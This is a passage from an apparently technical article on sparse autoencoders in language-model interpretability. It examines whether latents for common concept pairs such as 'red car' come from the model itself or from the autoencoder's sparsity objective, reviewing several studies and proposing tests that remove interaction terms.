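Here f₁ is the strength of the first latent and d₁ is its direction. The dictionary usually has far more directions than the activation has dimensions. As Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, training adjusts both steps to minimise

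squared reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. In one common version, the penalty is the sum of the strengths, and every direction has length 1. Another version, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation.

Suppose red and car are vectors of length 1 at right angles, and the activation for "red car" is their sum, (1, 1). A dictionary can reconstruct this activation perfectly in two ways.

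| Latents used | Strengths | Number active | Sum of strengths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "red" (1, 0) and "car" (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| "red car" (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

The pair latent reduces the penalty by 0.59λ every time "red car" occurs. If the training sample contains "red car" 1,000 times and "vermilion carburettor" once, a latent for the first reduces the total penalty by 590λ and a latent for the second reduces it by 0.59λ. The number of latents is limited, so the common pair is much more likely to get a latent.

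In this example the model represents both pairs as sums, and only the autoencoder uses the shortcut. The resulting dictionary would still look as the familiar-pair view predicts, with latents for common pairs and sums for rare ones.

Dictionary size also affects whether a pair gets its own entry, much as in Olah's example of coloured shapes. Leask and colleagues note that with three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six latents can store the parts and a dictionary of nine can store every combination. Two researchers studying the same model could therefore get different results, because only the larger dictionary would have a "blue square" latent.

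### When merging two concepts pays

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test on a tiny network for which the right answer was known. The network had two hidden dimensions and four input features, which can stand for two colours and two shapes. Every input had one colour and one shape. The hidden activation was a linear function of the input, so the activation for each coloured shape was exactly the sum of a part for its colour and a part for its shape.

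The autoencoders still learned mostly combinations. When the colour and shape in an input always had the same strength, only one of five autoencoders learned any separate feature for a colour or shape. The autoencoders learned the combinations more cleanly when the strengths varied independently.

Commenters objected that no colour or shape ever appeared alone in these inputs, so there was no reason for the autoencoder to treat colours and shapes as the basic parts. The researchers accepted this criticism of the equal-strength experiment. In a fairer version, 75 percent of the inputs contained only one colour or one shape. More autoencoders then found the separate features, but not reliably.

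Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, calculated when merging concepts into one latent reduces the reconstruction error. They assumed that concepts are at right angles and always have the same strength, and that each latent contains a concept either fully or not at all. Under these assumptions, representing a pair takes up one of the allowed active latents if the pair has its own latent, and two if its concepts have separate latents. The autoencoder can also leave out one of the concepts, but this increases the error.

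Their smallest example has three concepts and two latents, both of which can be active at once. Let the concepts be red, car and rust, and suppose the dictionary starts with latents for "car" and "rust", so it always misses red. Two changes could reduce the error:

- Replacing "car" with "red car" helps if more than half of the cars in the data are red.
- Replacing "rust" with "red car" helps if red cars without rust are more common than all cases of rust except rusty red cars.

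The first condition is hard to meet, but the second only requires a pair to be more common than some other concept. By this reasoning, a dictionary with too few latents to cover every concept should include some very common pairs and leave out rare concepts.

Merging depends on how often concepts occur together, which is different from how strongly they are associated. If red and car each appear in 90 percent of inputs, independently of each other, they are not associated. But they occur together in 81 percent of inputs, and car appears without red in only 9 percent, so the first condition holds. If each appears in one input in a thousand, and a quarter of the inputs containing one also contain the other, they are strongly associated but the first condition fails. On the familiar-pair view, joint frequency also causes dedicated representations, so the artefact and the effect are easy to confuse.

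An autoencoder can merge features even when it has enough latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves that if an autoencoder can use fewer latents at once than there are features present, minimising reconstruction error pushes it to mix features that occur together. A researcher can therefore create pair latents by setting the limit on active latents too low.

A clear label does not show that a latent is a basic unit either, since "red car" is easy to describe. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine common quality measures on published autoencoders for Gemma. Their theory predicts more mixing when the limits on error and the number of active latents are tighter. In 89 percent of comparisons among the TopK autoencoders, automated interpretability scores, which use a language model as a judge, favored the autoencoder predicted to mix more. However, the prediction is about the best possible autoencoders,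 and trained ones may fall short of that.

### What happens when the dictionary changes

If latents were the model's own basic units, a larger dictionary should keep the latents of a smaller one and add any that were missing. Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Some latents in the larger dictionaries contained new information. Others closely resembled several latents in a smaller dictionary, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

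To split such latents into parts, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents from the first. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein split into several parts, including ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance.

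These parts explained only 55 percent of the variation in the latents' directions. The remaining 45 percent could include something specific to Einstein, or further parts left out of a sum of about four. Splitting a latent into parts therefore does not prove that it is only their sum. A useful test for "red car" is to subtract everything in the latent's direction that lies along red and car, and see what remains.

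The autoencoder's training objective also affects how many merged latents appear. *MetaSAEs* (2026) adds a penalty for latents that can be broken down into others, and reports that this makes the latents more atomic. The language model is the same with or without the penalty, so at least some of the merging comes from the autoencoder.

However, autoencoders keep some concepts that occur together in separate latents. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, looking within each model for latents that tend to fire on the same tokens. They scored each pair of latents by dividing the number of tokens on which both fired by the number on which at least one did, then grouped the latents with the highest scores.

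One group of latents in GPT-2 Small had one for each day of the week and an eighth that fired when no space came before the day. "Friday" without a space activated the Friday latent and the eighth latent about equally, so this combination had no latent of its own. The eighth latent looked like a second Tuesday latent when viewed alone, and the researchers recognized its role only when they looked at the whole group.

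In Gemma, three latents responded to quantities before the word "of". One fired on every such phrase, another mainly on "some of" and the third mainly on "all of". "Many of" activated the "some" latent more than the "all" latent, and "almost all of" did the reverse. An autoencoder with about 22 active latents per token instead of 80 had a similar group with more distinct categories. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this autoencoder represented the phrases less as combinations, which a stricter limit on active latents should cause.

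Groups of latents that fire together became smaller and rarer as the dictionaries grew. Clarke and colleagues think more detailed latents can fire more independently. The same trend would appear if larger dictionaries gave more combinations their own latents, because a "red car" latent removes the need for "red" and "car" to fire together. So the trend doesn't mean that the autoencoder has found more basic parts.

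### Adding products to the decoder

When a pair has an interaction, an ordinary autoencoder can only give the pair its own latent or leave the interaction out of the reconstruction. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) adds another option. Its decoder starts with the usual sum, then adds a vector for each pair of latents, multiplied by the product of their strengths, and similar terms for triples. If "red" has strength 2 and "car" has strength 3, their pair vector enters the reconstruction with weight 6.

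One PolySAE example is "Starbucks", where latents for stars and for coffee or tea are active together. An ordinary autoencoder needs a Starbucks latent to distinguish the company from a text that merely mentions stars and coffee, but PolySAE can use the product of the two latents' activations instead.

The researchers tested whether these product terms just reflect how often two latents occur together. For each pair of latents in GPT-2 Small, they computed an interaction strength, the length of the pair vector, which depends only on the decoder's trained weights. They then counted how many token positions in a million web texts had both latents among the 64 active ones. Across pairs, the correlation between interaction strength and this count was 0.06. In an ordinary autoencoder, the covariance between two latents' activation strengths had a correlation of 0.82 with the count.

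The second correlation, 0.82, is high largely because of how covariance is defined. Covariance is the average product of two latents' strengths minus the product of their averages, and the product of the strengths is zero unless both latents are active. Covariance therefore tends to be large for latents that are often active together. The useful result is the 0.06, and comparing it with 0.82 adds little.

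This result counts against a simple version of the familiar-pair view, in which the interaction grows steadily with how often two concepts occur together. It is weak evidence against the full view for several reasons:

- Two latents can fire together without forming a phrase. A latent for news articles and one for plural nouns might do so constantly.
- PolySAE still has ordinary latents, and one of them could represent "red car". The product of "red" and "car" would then have little left to add, so the most familiar pairs could have the weakest product terms.
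- The pair vectors for about 134 million pairs are all combinations of only 64 shared directions, so the decoder has little room for a direction that serves one pair.
- The familiar-pair view predicts dedicated representations only for pairs that are common enough and whose parts predict the next word badly. An overall correlation could miss them.

The product terms also did little to improve the reconstructions. Compared with ordinary autoencoders of the same type, the error was slightly higher in seven of twelve cases, unchanged in two and lower in three. If activations contained large interactions that ordinary latents couldn't capture, the more flexible decoder should have reduced the error. That decoder did produce latents that worked better for tasks such as classifying news topics, with an average gain of about 8 percent.

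Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 by adding the directions of two latents to its activations. When they added PolySAE's "Canada" and "oil" directions, the model completed a prompt about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". Steering raised the target word's rank in 71 percent of the 324 combinations of prompt and concept. But they added only the two ordinary directions, without the pair vector, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the interaction. If anything, it suggests that later layers can produce "Keystone" from a plain sum of the "Canada" and "oil" directions.

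Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, looked for interactions in what an autoencoder leaves out. Claflin trained a second network to predict the reconstruction error in OpenLLaMA 3B from the strengths of the latents, using both a sum and products. This reduced the error by 23 percent. The sum, which has no pair terms, accounted for 95.5 percent of that correction and the products for 4.5 percent.

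Claflin then compared texts that were formal or informal and emotional or neutral, and found an entry in the second network that responded strongly to these differences. Fixing that entry at different strengths changed the scores of words such as "therefore", "devastated", "yeah" and "totally". The change for informal emotional words differed from what the separate effects of formality and emotion predicted (p = 0.027). Fixing the additive part did not have this effect.

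This is weak evidence that the model combines formality and emotion nonlinearly. The entry was one of the most responsive of 7,500, so a p-value of 0.027 is not very convincing. The 2×2 comparison also concerns the words whose scores changed, and a single direction, such as one for teenage slang, can raise the score of "totally" more than those of the other words without any interaction in the model.

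### When single effects predict the joint effect

Even if every activation were a sum of latents, the latents' effects on the model's output need not add up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how close these effects come to adding up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer, removed different subsets of them, and recorded the effect on the output. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including anything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

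For two latents, the pair effect is

output with both − output with the first only − output with the second only + output with neither

Apart from a factor of 4, this is the interaction term of the four-way split, applied to the model's output instead of its activations. Ma and colleagues averaged the pair effect over many choices of other latents to keep.

They then fitted two models to some of the subsets and predicted the outputs for the others. The first model used only the effects of single latents, and the second also included pair effects. The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

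| Latents or directions combined | Single effects only | With pair effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latents already active, average over three models and six tasks | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| 16 steering directions added to Llama 3.1 8B, on exam questions | 0.587 | 0.779 |

When researchers remove latents that are already active, the effects of removing each one alone are almost enough to predict the combined effect. Separate effects are much less accurate predictors when researchers add steering directions, perhaps because these push the activation to values it would not normally reach. But Mueller and colleagues found that strengthening two latents together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the result may depend on the directions and on the output measured.

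The sum of the single effects equals the combined effect if the rest of the model responds linearly over the tested range. The sum was usually more accurate in later layers, where less computation remains. Removing only half of each latent's contribution also made it more accurate in eight of nine cases. In all three models, effects were closer to additive for copying and subject-verb agreement than for recalling facts.

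Autoencoder latents also came closer to additivity than other directions in the same space. When Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 contributions without changing their total, the share of variation that single effects could not explain increased in all 18 comparisons. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, it rose from 2 to 12 percent. The latents are therefore better units for predicting behaviour than arbitrary directions, although this doesn't mean that each one is a basic part.

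A pair effect in the output does not show that the activation contains a pair term. In the red wine vinegar example, "red" doubled the odds of "vinegar" over "was" and "wine" multiplied them by 50. If the starting odds are 1 to 1,000, the probability of "vinegar" is 0.1 percent with neither word, 0.2 percent with "red", 4.8 percent with "wine" and 9.1 percent with both. The pair effect on the probability is about 4 percentage points, even though the two words' effects on the underlying scores add exactly.

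### Latents that disappear from a yellow shovel

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether the latents for a pair are simply those for its parts, listed together. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" and some more for "yellow". Wide autoencoders came close to this on artificial activations that the researchers had built as sums.

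Real models behaved differently. The researchers put 200 nouns into the sentence "This is a …" and added up to five adjectives before each noun. Adding adjectives typically turned off 20 to 60 percent of the latents that were active at the noun without them. This share grew with each adjective and was often larger in deeper layers. The general pattern was similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

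Overlap between directions could switch off some latents, but Bolik and colleagues think it can't explain the size of the loss. Another possibility is absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one. For example, a "yellow shovel" latent might switch off the "shovel" latent. But autoencoders designed to reduce absorption lost latents in much the same way. In the middle layers, about 60 percent of the lost latents had been detectable in an earlier layer, so the model may already have used some of them.

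The loss of a latent doesn't by itself show that the two concepts interact in the activations. An encoder turns a latent on when its input passes a threshold, and simple addition can move that input below the threshold. Suppose "shovel" gives a latent an input of 0.3 and "yellow" adds −0.4. The latent is active for "shovel" and inactive for "yellow shovel", even though the two inputs add exactly. In one Gemma model, about 80 percent of the lost latents that had been active earlier had inputs close to zero at the noun, which suggests that they faded out rather than being strongly suppressed.

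The sentences also differed in grammar. In "This is a shovel", the noun comes right after "a", and some latents may respond to that position. Comparing "yellow shovel" with "blue shovel" would keep the grammar the same. Running the four-way split on the inputs to each latent, before the threshold, would then show whether yellow affects shovels differently from other objects.

### Testing a pair term by removing it

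Switching off a "red car" latent can remove more than the part specific to the pair, so if the model's predictions get worse, that may not show that the model uses that part. In the first worked example, the activation for "red car" was (2, 3, 1), and only the third coordinate was specific to the pair. If a single latent reconstructs the whole activation, switching it off also removes red and car, and the predictions would get worse even if the model never used the third coordinate.

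Researchers should instead remove only the leftover, (0, 0, 1), which they can calculate from the four prompts without a dictionary, and compare the effect with that of removing a random vector of the same length. If removing the leftover harms the predictions after "red car" more, the model uses the interaction. They could also insert (2, 3, 0) and then (2, 3, 1) into a neutral prompt and compare the results, as in Xu's last experiment.

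To test further whether the model has a dedicated representation of "red car", researchers could replace the leftover for that pair with the one for "red truck" or "blue car". If the predictions stay just as good, the model is using a more general interaction, like the one for two-month gaps that Arora and colleagues moved between pairs of months. If only the original leftover works, and it keeps working in new contexts, the case for a dedicated representation is much stronger.

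As with Xu's personas, later layers may use the words still in the prompt to rebuild what was removed. Researchers would therefore have to calculate and remove the leftover at every later layer and at every position where the model could combine the two words again.

Dictionaries are useful for finding candidate pairs, but their pair latents will mostly represent common combinations. Researchers should therefore choose pairs from phrase counts and run the removal test on each one, whether or not the dictionary has a latent for it.
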